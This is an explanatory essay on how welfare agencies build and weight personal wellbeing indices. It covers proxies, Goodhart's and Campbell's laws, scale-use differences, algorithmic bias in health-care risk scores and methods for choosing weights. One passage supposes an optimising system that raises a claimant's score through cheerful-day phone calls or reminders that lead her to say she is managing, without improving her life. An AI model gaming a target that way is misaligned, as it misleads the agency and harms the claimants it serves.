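# Can algorithms optimise a personal wellbeing index? How the measure distorts and who sets its weights

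## What a welfare algorithm has to be given

A wellbeing index is a single number that represents how well a person's life is going. It is calculated by a formula from measurements of several aspects of that life, such as health, mobility, income or companionship. Economists often build such indices to assess whole societies. A welfare agency can use one to decide how much money or how many hours of care an individual claimant receives, or their place in a queue. In this setting, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that leads from the claimant's answers to that decision, whether it is a flowchart on paper or a trained neural network.

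Aged care in Australia runs partly on such an algorithm. *The Method for Assigning Priority Levels (MAPLe)* (Hirdes, Poss and Curtin-Telegdi, 2008) describes an older one that researchers in Canada built. An assessor completes a standard home-care assessment when a client enters the service and again every six months, using whatever is available from an interview, direct observation, relatives, patient records and care staff. The algorithm takes 44 items from that assessment, according to *Method for Assigning Priority Levels in Acute Care (MAPLe-AC) predicts outcomes*. It assigns a priority level from 1 to 5, and a higher level means a stronger claim on care.

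### From answers to an allocation

In an invented case, a council assessor spends an hour with each of two people, going through the same questionnaire. Joan is 81 and lives alone. Since a fall last winter, she has had trouble washing and dressing, she is slow on the stairs, and her friends have mostly stopped visiting. Arthur has advanced Parkinson's disease, needs help with nearly everything, and lives with his daughter's family.

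The assessor turns the answers into a score on each dimension, from 0 (no need) to 10 (complete dependence or isolation). The set of separate scores is the person's need profile. To combine them, the council has to give each dimension a weight, which sets how much that aspect of life counts relative to the others. Suppose the council's index is 100 minus ten times the weighted average of the need scores, so that a higher number means a better life.

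| | Joan | Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Washing and dressing | 6 | 9 |
| Moving about | 4 | 8 |
| Company | 9 | 2 |
| Index with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 40 | 27 |
| Index with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 31 | 48 |

Arthur is much worse off than Joan under the first set of dimension weights and much better off under the second, though nothing about either of them has changed.

The council now has six spare hours of help a week to give to either Joan or Arthur. Suppose that, with the first set of weights, the hours would raise Joan's index by 12 points and Arthur's by 9, because his illness leaves less for a helper to improve. If a point counts the same whoever gains it, Joan gets the hours. But the council may decide that a point gained by anyone with an index below 30 should count one and a half times. Arthur's 9 points then count as 13.5, and he gets the hours. That multiplier is a person weight,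 which sets how much a gain to one person counts relative to an equal gain to another. Economists call the whole formula a social welfare function. It combines many people's wellbeing into a single value and ranks outcomes by that value.

Joan eventually gets a letter with a number of hours in it, or a refusal. By then someone has decided what to measure, how to weight the dimensions and how to weight Joan against Arthur, and she can see none of these decisions in the result. The questionnaire had no item on pain, for instance, or on whether she would rather struggle with her buttons than have a stranger dress her, and adjusting the weights later cannot supply the missing answers. She also cannot see that, under the first set of weights, one point of washing and dressing is worth two and a half points of company. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Composite indices and preference-based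 measures of wellbeing*, warns that composite indices often contain trade-offs that are hard to see. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, argue that setting the weights reflects value judgements about what wellbeing is, and conclude that whoever sets them should make them explicit enough for public scrutiny.

### What more data would settle

A larger dataset or a faster computer doesn't settle the argument over weights, because someone still has to choose which outcomes the algorithm should predict. The builders of the Canadian algorithm used records of close to 5,000 clients in Ontario, and looked for the assessment items that predicted three outcomes they had chosen: admission to a nursing home, signs of distress in the caregiver, and a judgement by the client or by others that the client would be better off living elsewhere. *A longitudinal study looking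 at and beyond care recipient health* describes these as indirect indicators of need. They are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing that matters.

The three outcomes are sensible proxies. Hirdes and colleagues report that the algorithm strongly predicted all three in the sample they used to build it, and that they then validated it with data from other provinces and five other countries. But an assessment item that predicted none of the three would not have been included on this basis, however much it mattered to the client. One of the outcomes, caregiver distress, can only occur where there is a caregiver, and Joan has none. Ten million records would make the predictions more accurate but would not change the choice of outcomes.

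Statisticians can also derive dimension weights from the pattern of the scores themselves, without asking anyone's opinion. Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme (2025) take this approach in *Optimizing data-driven weights in multidimensional indexes*, and they grant at the outset that assigning weights involves normative choices. The scores show how washing, mobility and company vary across a population, but someone still has to decide whether this variation is a good guide to their importance. More computing power does not remove the need for that decision. A computer can try a billion sets of weights and return the best one only if someone has defined "best", and that definition already contains the judgement about importance that the search was meant to provide.

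Data are still useful. Good data could show that two dimensions measure nearly the same thing, or that six hours a week would do less for Arthur than everyone assumed. They could also show that people in Joan's position would give up a lot of help with dressing in exchange for one regular visitor. This last kind of evidence comes closest to setting the weights by itself, because it seems only to record what people want. But setting weights by what people want takes a side in an old dispute about what wellbeing is.

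### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually divide the positions in that dispute into three groups, following a scheme Derek Parfit set out in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard account of them.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. An index built on it would track how Joan's days feel to her. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked, for life, without her knowing they were unreal. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that dismissing hedonism on a quick run through this one example is unsound.

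Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists adopted this view largely for practical reasons, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while choices reveal preferences that an analyst can rank and price. But people want things out of ignorance or habit. Joan may turn down a day centre because she has never seen one, so some desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were fully informed. Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy because the supply is free and endless. The addict satisfies many desires but seems no better off. This is a problem for anyone who aims to maximise satisfied desires, since one way to do so is to instil wants that are easy to meet.

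Objective list theories hold that certain things, usually including friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Critics find this elitist. Defenders can reply by adding autonomy to the list, or by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

A questionnaire about washing, mobility and company is in effect an objective list, whether or not its designer had a theory in mind. This often does no harm, because the theories agree that Joan would benefit from a visitor. She would enjoy the visit, she wants it, and friendship is on most lists. The theories disagree when she tells the assessor that she has got used to the quiet and is perfectly content. A hedonist who believes her will score her company dimension differently from someone who works from a list. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes Parfit's scheme and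 classifies the theories more finely, but the designer of Joan's questionnaire would still have to choose among them.

### Being badly off, being in need and being able to benefit

Agencies often say that they allocate support by need, but that doesn't settle these disputes, because "need" has at least two meanings. It can mean how badly off a person is or how much they would gain from support. In the example, Arthur is in greater need in the first sense, at 27 against Joan's 40, and Joan is in greater need in the second, since she would gain 12 points against his 9.

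*Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* sets out, for health care, a common analysis of need as a relation between a person, a thing and a goal. A patient needs a treatment if her health falls short of some target and the treatment would move her towards it. So a person can be extremely badly off and still not need a particular treatment, because it would not help her. But the size of the shortfall and the size of the possible gain can vary independently. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* describes a severely ill person and a fairly healthy one who stand to gain equally, perhaps because medicine has little to offer the first, and argues that any reasonable principle should find that the severely ill person has the greater need. On this combined view, need depends on both the shortfall and the capacity to benefit. How to weigh these against each other remains unsettled, and *Severity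 as a Priority Setting Criterion* calls this a delicate issue.

Other definitions of need put more emphasis on benefit. *Equity in health care utilization in Chile* reports a popular one, which defines need as the care a person requires to reach the greatest possible improvement in health within the resources available. The same article cites the economists Culyer and Wagstaff, who found that spending according to need does not necessarily make people's health more equal, and that the result depends on the definition used. Norway has made its choice more openly than most. It measures the severity of a condition by the good years of life the patient loses compared with a reference life. Severity then acts as a person weight because, as *Adaptation and illness severity* explains, Norway will spend more for the same benefit when the recipient is more severely ill.

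The distinction also affects how to read a score like the Canadian one. A high probability of entering a nursing home identifies someone in trouble, but it doesn't measure how much another six hours a week would lower that probability. An agency that wants its hours to do the most good has to estimate that effect separately.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

So far the number has only had to describe Joan and Arthur correctly as they are. A further problem appears when an institution starts to act on it, and the classic statement of that problem comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, with Andrew Crockett, studied whether the quantity of money gave early warning of changes in output and prices. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that the relationship at first looked quite stable. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach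 to monetary management, which Goodhart (1984) described in *Problems of Monetary Management* as troublesome to operate. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting a figure that had moved with it, and that in most cases the link broke once the figure became the target.

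Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In a version in his 1984 book, the regularity simply collapses whenever a government relies on it for control. The earlier "tend to" is worth keeping because it allows for a measure that is distorted under pressure without collapsing, and anyone who hopes to optimise a wellbeing index needs that to be possible.

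Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everybody expects to get one.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from studying public programmes. His 1976 essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011), proposes what he called two pessimistic laws: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second law goes beyond Goodhart, who was concerned with a relationship between numbers. Campbell's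 evidence, which he admitted was mostly anecdotal, includes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service, so the office got worse at its job even though its placement figures were perhaps accurate.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The term is also useful in a looser sense, for any weakening or reversal of that relationship. The causes range from ordinary measurement error to deliberate gaming.

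### Describing, ranking and steering

How much of this applies to a wellbeing index depends on what the council does with it. If the council only published a yearly average for all its residents, Joan's answers wouldn't affect anyone's support, and nobody would have much reason to distort them. Campbell noticed something similar in Chicago, where people trusted the census figures more than the vote counts, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and hardly any protected the census. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

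The council could instead rank applicants by the index and help those who score below a cut-off. Ranking does not change applicants' lives, at least at first, but some people will fall below the cut-off only because they were assessed on a bad morning. Once applicants and assessors learn where the cut-off is, they also have a reason to aim for scores below it.

Or the council could hand the index to a system that searches for whatever raises it. Such a system might vary the timing of visits, the choice of helper, the equipment in the bathroom and the wording of the follow-up questions, and keep every change that is followed by better scores. Joan's index goes up if a regular visitor comes, but also if the follow-up call reaches her on a cheerful day, or if a friendly reminder beforehand leads her to say that she is managing. If the system is told only to raise the number, nothing in its instructions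 favours the visitor, and it may well settle on a cheap phone call. The greater the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the system searches, the more likely it is to find ways to raise the score without improving Joan's life. Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, by definition makes a measure the target.

Anyone who calls the optimisation of a wellbeing index feasible is therefore making three claims. The first is that an assessor can capture enough of Joan's life for the number to mean what the council takes it to mean. The second is that the number will keep tracking her life while a system works to raise it. The third is that whoever sets the dimension weights and the person weights does so legitimately, and Joan and Arthur are entitled to ask what gives them the right. Each claim can fail even if another holds. An index that passed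 every test of measurement could stop tracking her life within a year of becoming a target, and one that held up under optimisation could still enforce an exchange rate between dressing and company that no one in the town had agreed to.

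## Measuring one person's wellbeing and weighting its parts

The council measured Joan's life with a list of needs. It could instead have asked her a single question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The scale that *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) describes as the de facto standard runs from 0 ("completely dissatisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied") and leaves the respondent to decide what the numbers in between mean. This approach is attractive because the council doesn't have to choose dimension weights. Joan weighs her knees against her empty evenings herself, and the council receives only her overall score.

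Analysts who compare the value for money of public programmes have built a unit, the WELLBY, on the life satisfaction question. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A befriending scheme that raises the satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs, and if the scheme costs £50,000, each one costs £500. Analysts who calculate this way assume that a step from 2 to 3 is equal to a step from 7 to 8, that one person's step is equal to another's, and that people's answers reflect everything that matters to them.

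A life satisfaction question may not capture everything people want. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, by the economist Miles Kimball, describes a study in which he, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and others gave people hypothetical choices. Respondents were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied, so they seem to want something from income that the satisfaction question doesn't measure. The group reports that the gap persists under conditions that make other explanations less plausible, such as that people predict well but choose badly. If they are right, an agency that judged everything by life satisfaction would undervalue a cash payment compared with a visit.

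### When two people both answer 7

People use the same scale differently, so Joan's 7 may describe a worse life than Arthur's 7. This hinders any comparison between claimants and affects how much an agency can infer from a change in one claimant's score.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for a way to measure how differently people use rating scales. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate their own lives from 0 to 100 and to answer calibration questions, in which they rated things that ought to look the same to everybody, such as how dark a circle is. Respondents who gave high numbers on the calibration questions tended to give high numbers to their own lives too, and people who spread their answers widely on one set did so on the other. Two quantities per person described most of the pattern: a shifter,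 which moves all of someone's answers up or down, and a stretcher, which sets how much of the scale they use.

Suppose Joan and Arthur are both at 60 on a common scale. Joan always reports ten points less than her common score, so she answers 50. Arthur keeps his answers near the middle. He reports 20 plus 0.6 times his common score, so he answers 56. If both improve by 20 points on the common scale, Joan's answer rises by 20 and Arthur's by only 12, and an agency that compared their gains would wrongly conclude that the help had done more for Joan. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers removes the effect of Joan's constant shift (the shifter) but not of Arthur's narrower range (the stretcher).

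Differences in how people use rating scales are large. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for them and for random error in the answers, the variance in reported wellbeing across the sample fell by more than half. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was general, meaning that it affected a person's answers on every subject. When the same people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variance in the shifter and nearly nine tenths of that in the stretcher persisted. As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100, and the correction made those ratings match height in ordinary units more closely.

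Most surveys, however, have room for only a few calibration questions per person, and with so few, the corrected score for an individual is biased and noisy. The researchers therefore estimate averages, variances and correlations for groups. A statistician could use their method to check whether older claimants in general use the scale differently from younger ones, but the council cannot yet rely on it to correct Joan's own answer. The method also depends on assumptions that Kaiser (2026) sets out in comments on the paper, including that everyone perceives the circles alike and that one person's scale is a straight-line transformation of another's. The sample was not representative. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a public evaluation of the working paper, treats the available version as interim.

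Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that a sizeable group of people use only a few focal values on the satisfaction scale, and that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does so. Ignoring this leads to underestimates of how much education and income add to satisfaction. An agency that ranked people by their satisfaction scores would therefore make errors that differ systematically by education.

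### Getting used to hardship

Imagine a man who loses the use of his legs at 50. His life satisfaction falls from 8 to 4, and three years later he reports 7. He may have built a life he enjoys nearly as much as the old one. He may feel much as he did in the first year but have changed what he means by 7, now that he knows how bad things can get. Or he may have stopped wanting things he can no longer have. Amartya Sen has long objected to satisfaction measures because people in lasting deprivation often adjust their hopes to it, so their contentment is weak evidence of how well off they are.

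The sequence 8, 4, 7 fits all three explanations, which have different implications for policy. Benjamin and colleagues warn that changes in how people use the scale could be mistaken for hedonic adaptation, the return of good feeling after a misfortune. Repeating the calibration questions at each interview would help to distinguish the two, at least for groups. It would not detect lowered hopes, because someone who wants less really is more satisfied.

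An agency that allocates by WELLBYs will see little to gain from giving this man a better wheelchair, while one that scores his mobility will see as much need in the third year as in the first. I would not assume the mobility score is the safer measure, because if he has built a good life, that score doesn't reflect it.

### Whether the steps are even

Averaging satisfaction scores, or adding them up into WELLBYs, assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, and conclusions can depend on that assumption. If everyone in one ward of the town answers 6, while in another half the people answer 4 and half answer 9, the second ward has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But if the steps near the top are small, so that a 9 is really worth 7.5, the second ward's average drops to 5.75 and the order reverses. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that some stretching of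 the scale could reverse virtually any finding of this kind. Ordered probit, a statistical technique that many economists preferred because it appears to use only the order of the answers, does not solve the problem. Fabian et al. (2024) show that in most applications it relies on closely related assumptions.

The best evidence so far on how uneven the steps are comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026). They surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain. After answering the life satisfaction question, respondents used sliders to place each number on a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random places to avoid suggesting an answer. The researchers scored each person's spacing as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means even steps, and 1 means a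 single step covers the whole scale. The average in their preferred analysis was 0.174. About 36 per cent of those who passed the checks said they had wanted the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5.

So the scale is slightly uneven. To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers and calculated how uneven the scale would have to be to reverse the sign of each one. If any spacing is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign. With spacing about as uneven as the survey found, the share falls to 25 per cent, and almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers' conclusions rest on can change sign.

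Estimates of relative size are much less reliable. In American data on 1.2 million people, assuming even steps between points on the satisfaction scale, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With a plausible unevenness of 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less confident about how it compares with a loss of income, and a dimension weight is that kind of comparison.

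### Lists of needs and predicted costs

A list of needs avoids some of these problems. An assessor can watch Joan climb the stairs, and her mobility score won't rise just because she is more cheerful. Sen's capability approach refines this by assessing what a person is able to do and be. It distinguishes someone who stays at home because she likes it there from someone who can't manage the front step, although both spend the day indoors.

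But a list contains only what its designer thought of. Decancq and Lugo point out that leaving a dimension off amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so the council's questionnaire, which has no item on pain, in effect gives pain no weight. The problem of uneven steps also affects the assessor's scores. Going from 4 to 6 on washing might mean needing a rail in the shower, and going from 8 to 10 might mean needing two carers, yet both change the weighted average by the same amount.

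The remaining option is to predict something the agency already records, such as admissions or spending. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes proxies that include only part of what matters, such as the council's list, from proxies that merely correlate with it, such as spending. Spending is tempting because the records are complete and already in a single unit.

American health systems bought software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. One such product covered 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and White patients to whom this product had given the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more active chronic conditions, so the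 score understated their need relative to that of White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The software predicted costs accurately. But American health care spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill they were. Joan would also fare badly under such a system, because she has managed without help so far and a model trained on past spending would forecast low spending on her.

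The researchers then worked with the developer, and a version that predicted health along with cost reduced the disparity they had measured by 84 per cent. Stoyanovich and Wood include the case among the readings for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Changing the target was an improvement, but a count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and people with poor access to care see doctors less often.

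### What a weight commits the council to

Whatever it measures, a council with more than one dimension has to combine them. Decancq and Lugo write the index in a form general enough to cover most of those in use:

I = (w₁x₁^β + w₂x₂^β + … )^(1/β)

Each x is how well the person is doing on one dimension, on a common scale where higher is better. The weights w add up to one. The number β sets how easily a good result on one dimension makes up for a bad result on another. With β at 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, like the council's. As β approaches 0, it becomes a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the values together, so a very low value on any dimension lowers the index more than it would in an ordinary average.

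From this they derive the trade-off, meaning how many points of dimension 2 a person could lose in return for one more point of dimension 1 without any change in the index:

trade-off = (w₁ / w₂) × (x₂ / x₁)^(1 − β)

If someone scores 2 for washing and 8 for company, with equal weights, a point of washing is worth one point of company in the weighted average but four in the geometric mean. The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate only when β is 1 and the scales are unchanged. If the analyst first converts a measure, for instance by taking the logarithm of income, the exchange rate also depends on the slope of that conversion.

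The trade-offs implied by an index's weights are easy to miss. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries, gives equal weight to life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 it was a simple average that used the logarithm of income, so an extra thousand dollars raised a rich country's score much less than a poor one's. Decancq and Lugo calculate that an extra year of life therefore counted as much as nearly $7,000 of income in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

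In 2010 the programme switched to a geometric mean to make it harder for a country to offset a failure on one dimension with success on another. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the change had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that the implicit value of extra schooling was now many times its economic return. The formula explains the first result because, with β at 0, the money value of a year of life also depends on the country's income score divided by its life expectancy score. If those are 0.3 and 0.6, as they might be in a poor country, the value halves. This could happen without anyone intending it, and most users of the index would not have known.

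Francisco Rodríguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs are irrelevant to it and that it is even incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez also thought the old index deficient because its trade-offs were constant, which is hard to maintain if trade-offs don't matter. Ravallion's argument is stronger, at least for an index used to make decisions. But Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the alternative family of indices Ravallion proposed gave more sensible trade-offs and less sensible rankings of countries. A council would be wise to check both the trade-offs and the rankings before it adopts a formula.

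### Ways of choosing the weights

We can compare the methods using three invented claimants. Their needs are scored from 0 to 10, and a higher score now means a greater need.

| | Daily living | Health | Isolation | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4.33 | **5.8** | 3.9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.67 | 4.0 | **6.5** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 | **5.67** | 5.0 | 4.5 |

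Each of them comes first under a different set of weights. The council has one place to offer, so it decides who gets it when it chooses the weights.

Equal weights are the most common choice, and they put C first. They are simple and look neutral to people with no firm view about which dimension matters most. Decancq and Lugo quote two economists who call equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Yet when those two economists asked development researchers to weight the parts of the Human Development Index, the average answer did not differ significantly from equal weights. The neutrality of equal weights depends on how the designer divides up the questionnaire. Suppose the designer splits daily living into washing, dressing and eating, and each item keeps the original daily living score. Five equally weighted items then give daily living a total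 weight of 0.6, and A comes first with 5.8.

Statistical methods take the weights from the data. One method gives more weight to rarer deprivations, on the theory that it is worse to lack what almost everyone else has. Another, principal component analysis, finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between people. This avoids double counting when two items measure nearly the same need. But it gives little weight to a dimension that doesn't move with the others, and isolation could easily be one, since fit people can be lonely too. C would then lose her place because her problem is unusual. The weights also change whenever the data do, so a claimant's score could fall from one year to the next even if nothing in her life had changed.

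Or the council could ask experts. In one procedure, each expert divides a fixed number of points between the dimensions. In another, they compare the dimensions two at a time and say how much more important one is. Experts can explain their reasons, and they know things that claimants may not, such as how quickly an untreated condition gets worse. How much they agree varies. Decancq and Lugo report that 27 specialists on active citizenship held differing views of its components, whereas 400 German experts from very different backgrounds gave consistent weights to air pollution indicators. But even unanimous experts would be imposing their idea of a good life on people who may not share it, and whoever picks the panel has a large influence on the result.

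Stated preference methods derive the weights from choices that members of the public say they would make. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and their co-authors favour an index that combines many separate ratings of life, weighted in this way. If a respondent can't decide between two extra points of company and four extra points of mobility, a point of company is worth two points of mobility to her. Enough such choices from enough people yield an average weight for each dimension. The index would then include things that the satisfaction question misses, and its weights would come from the people whose lives it describes. But most respondents have never needed help to dress and are guessing what it would be like. The trade-offs are also measured in points on each person's own scale, and people differ in how high they rate the same circumstances and how widely they spread their ratings. Kimball and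 his co-authors call the approach promising but say that it still faces theoretical and practical challenges.

An analyst can avoid hypothetical questions by using satisfaction data. The analyst estimates how strongly satisfaction varies with daily living, health and isolation across many people, and uses the coefficients as weights. But health problems and trouble with daily living often occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the ratios between coefficients are sensitive to the spacing of the scale. Like every method so far, this one also gives A, B and C the same weights, though they may disagree about what matters.

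Using each person's own weights would respect that disagreement. Suppose C says she has always been solitary and gives isolation a weight of only 0.1, with 0.5 for daily living and 0.4 for health. Her score falls to 4.5. A cares most about daily living, so he gives it 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, and scores 5.8. Each score now reflects the person's own priorities, but the council can't simply conclude that A is worse off, because the two scores use different weights. A vote could turn everyone's weights into a single set, an option that *What If We Voted On The Weights Of A Multidimensional Well-Being Index?* illustrates with Flemish data, but the people who lost the vote would again be scored using someone else's weights.

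Equivalent income is meant to preserve each person's own trade-offs while producing a common unit. The analyst fixes a reference state, such as good health, and asks what income in that state the person would consider exactly as good as their present life. Suppose B has £18,000 a year and a chronic illness, and would be equally content with £12,000 and good health. His equivalent income is £12,000. If A has £16,000 and would accept £13,000 to be able to look after himself, his equivalent income is £13,000, so B is worse off despite his larger income. Adaptation distorts equivalent income less than it distorts satisfaction scores. A man who has become more contented with everything, but would still give up the same sum to walk again, has the same equivalent income as before.

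The equivalent income method needs detailed information about what people would give up, which few agencies have, and the choice of reference state can change who comes out worse off. It is also troubling as a target for an agency to maximise, because rich people can offer more money for good health, so curing a rich patient usually adds more to total equivalent income than curing a poor one. Analysts sometimes use average prices from research on the value of longevity or schooling as a shortcut, but Decancq and Lugo report James Foster and Amartya Sen's objection that these prices were not designed for comparing people's wellbeing.

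"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each person the weights most favourable to them. Economists devised it to assess national economies, so that no government could complain of an unfair standard. For someone claiming support, the most favourable weights are those that make their need look greatest. With no limits, all the weight goes to each claimant's worst dimension, and A, B and C score 8, 8 and 9. If every dimension must have a weight of at least 0.2, the scores fall to 5.8, 6.0 and 7.0.

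Claimants have little reason to object to weights that suit them, but the method favours people with uneven scores. A fourth person with needs of 7, 7 and 7 would score 7 under any weights. Without limits on the weights, she would rank below A, even though her needs add up to 21 and A's to 13. Decancq and Lugo observe that there is no reason to think a dimension matters more to someone because of how they score on it. The minimum weights prevent the most extreme results, but someone has to choose those minimums too.

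None of these methods is good enough to replace the others. For an agency that must treat claimants alike, stated preferences seem the most defensible starting point, because they rest on the views of the people affected and produce one set of weights for everyone. Who has the authority to choose a method is a separate question. Decancq and Lugo end their survey by recommending that analysts judge any weights by the trade-offs they imply, then test how much the results depend on the weights.

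### Testing whether a ranking survives

Suppose the council can't agree on exact weights but agrees that each of the three dimensions should count for between 0.25 and 0.40. To find the smallest gap between two claimants' scores, it only has to check the corners of the permitted range, which are the six ways of assigning 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to the dimensions. This works because the score is a weighted sum, so the gap changes at a steady rate as the weights move, and its smallest value must lie at a corner.

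C comes first at all six corners. Her narrowest lead is at 0.35, 0.40, 0.25, where she scores 5.25 and B scores 5.0. The council members can therefore keep disagreeing about the weights and still agree that C has the strongest claim. Second place does depend on the weights. B is second at that corner, but A is second when daily living has 0.40, health 0.25 and isolation 0.35.

If the weights can range more widely, from 0.2 to 0.5, C no longer always ranks first. With weights of 0.5 on daily living, 0.3 on health and 0.2 on isolation, A overtakes her by 5.3 to 5.0. With 0.3 on daily living, 0.5 on health and 0.2 on isolation, B overtakes her by 5.5 to 5.0. C stays ahead of B as long as the weight on health is less than 0.2 above the weight on isolation. She stays ahead of A as long as the weight on daily living is below 0.2 plus 1.2 times the weight on isolation. The council can therefore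 debate whether health should be weighted more than 0.2 above isolation.

Another test draws weights at random and counts how often each person comes first. If every combination is equally likely, C comes first in about half of the draws, B in 26 per cent and A in 23 per cent. C's lead therefore doesn't depend on one peculiar choice of weights. But her share of the draws isn't the probability that she is the neediest, since nobody thinks that all weights are equally reasonable.

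Real rankings can be much more sensitive to the weights. Decancq and Lugo cite a study of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas, in which 134 could come first under some set of weights and 59 could come either first or last. Weights matter most when people who do badly on one dimension do well on another, as A, B and C do. A claimant with needs of 8, 8 and 9 would rank at or above all three whatever the weights, so the council could help her without agreeing on any.

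The test should also allow for errors in the scores. If the assessor had met C on a better day and put her isolation at 8, her score at the weights where her lead is smallest would drop from 5.25 to 5.0, level with B. With equal weights, only a three-point error would bring her level. The council can therefore defend giving its one place to C if it trusts the assessment and keeps to the narrower range of weights. If a second place opens up, it will need another basis for choosing between A and B.

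## Weighing one person's needs against another's

Dimension weights let the council calculate a number for each claimant. To divide its help, the council must also decide whether a point on Joan's index is worth the same as a point on Arthur's. That assumes somebody can compare the two, and for much of the twentieth century most economists thought nobody could, at least not scientifically.

The best-known objection came from Lionel Robbins, in a book of 1932 and a short comment of 1938. He recalled reading about an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism, in which everyone's happiness counts equally, to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the man, but could think of no observation that would prove him wrong. Joan's and Arthur's choices show how each of them ranks their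 own options, but not whose relief is greater. Robbins concluded that such comparisons rest on a value judgement, but not that governments should stop making them. In the comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist very slender. Many of his readers went further, and according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* most economists came to believe that every mind is totally inscrutable to others.

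John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people compare minds all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's place with that person's tastes and history. He argued that once an observer has allowed for every known difference that could explain why two people react differently, it is arbitrary to assume a further difference without evidence, as the Brahmin did. This reply works against the Brahmin but helps the council less, because two assessors who both try honestly to imagine Arthur's life may still imagine it differently.

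Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that a comparison can be useful without being exact. We can say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't say exactly how much less. Suppose the council knows only that one of Arthur's points is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 of Joan's. His gain of 9 is then worth between 7.2 and 10.8 of her points. Joan gains 12, so her gain is larger anywhere in that range. If the range were 0.5 to 2, his gain would be worth between 4.5 and 18 of her points, and the council could not tell who gained more.

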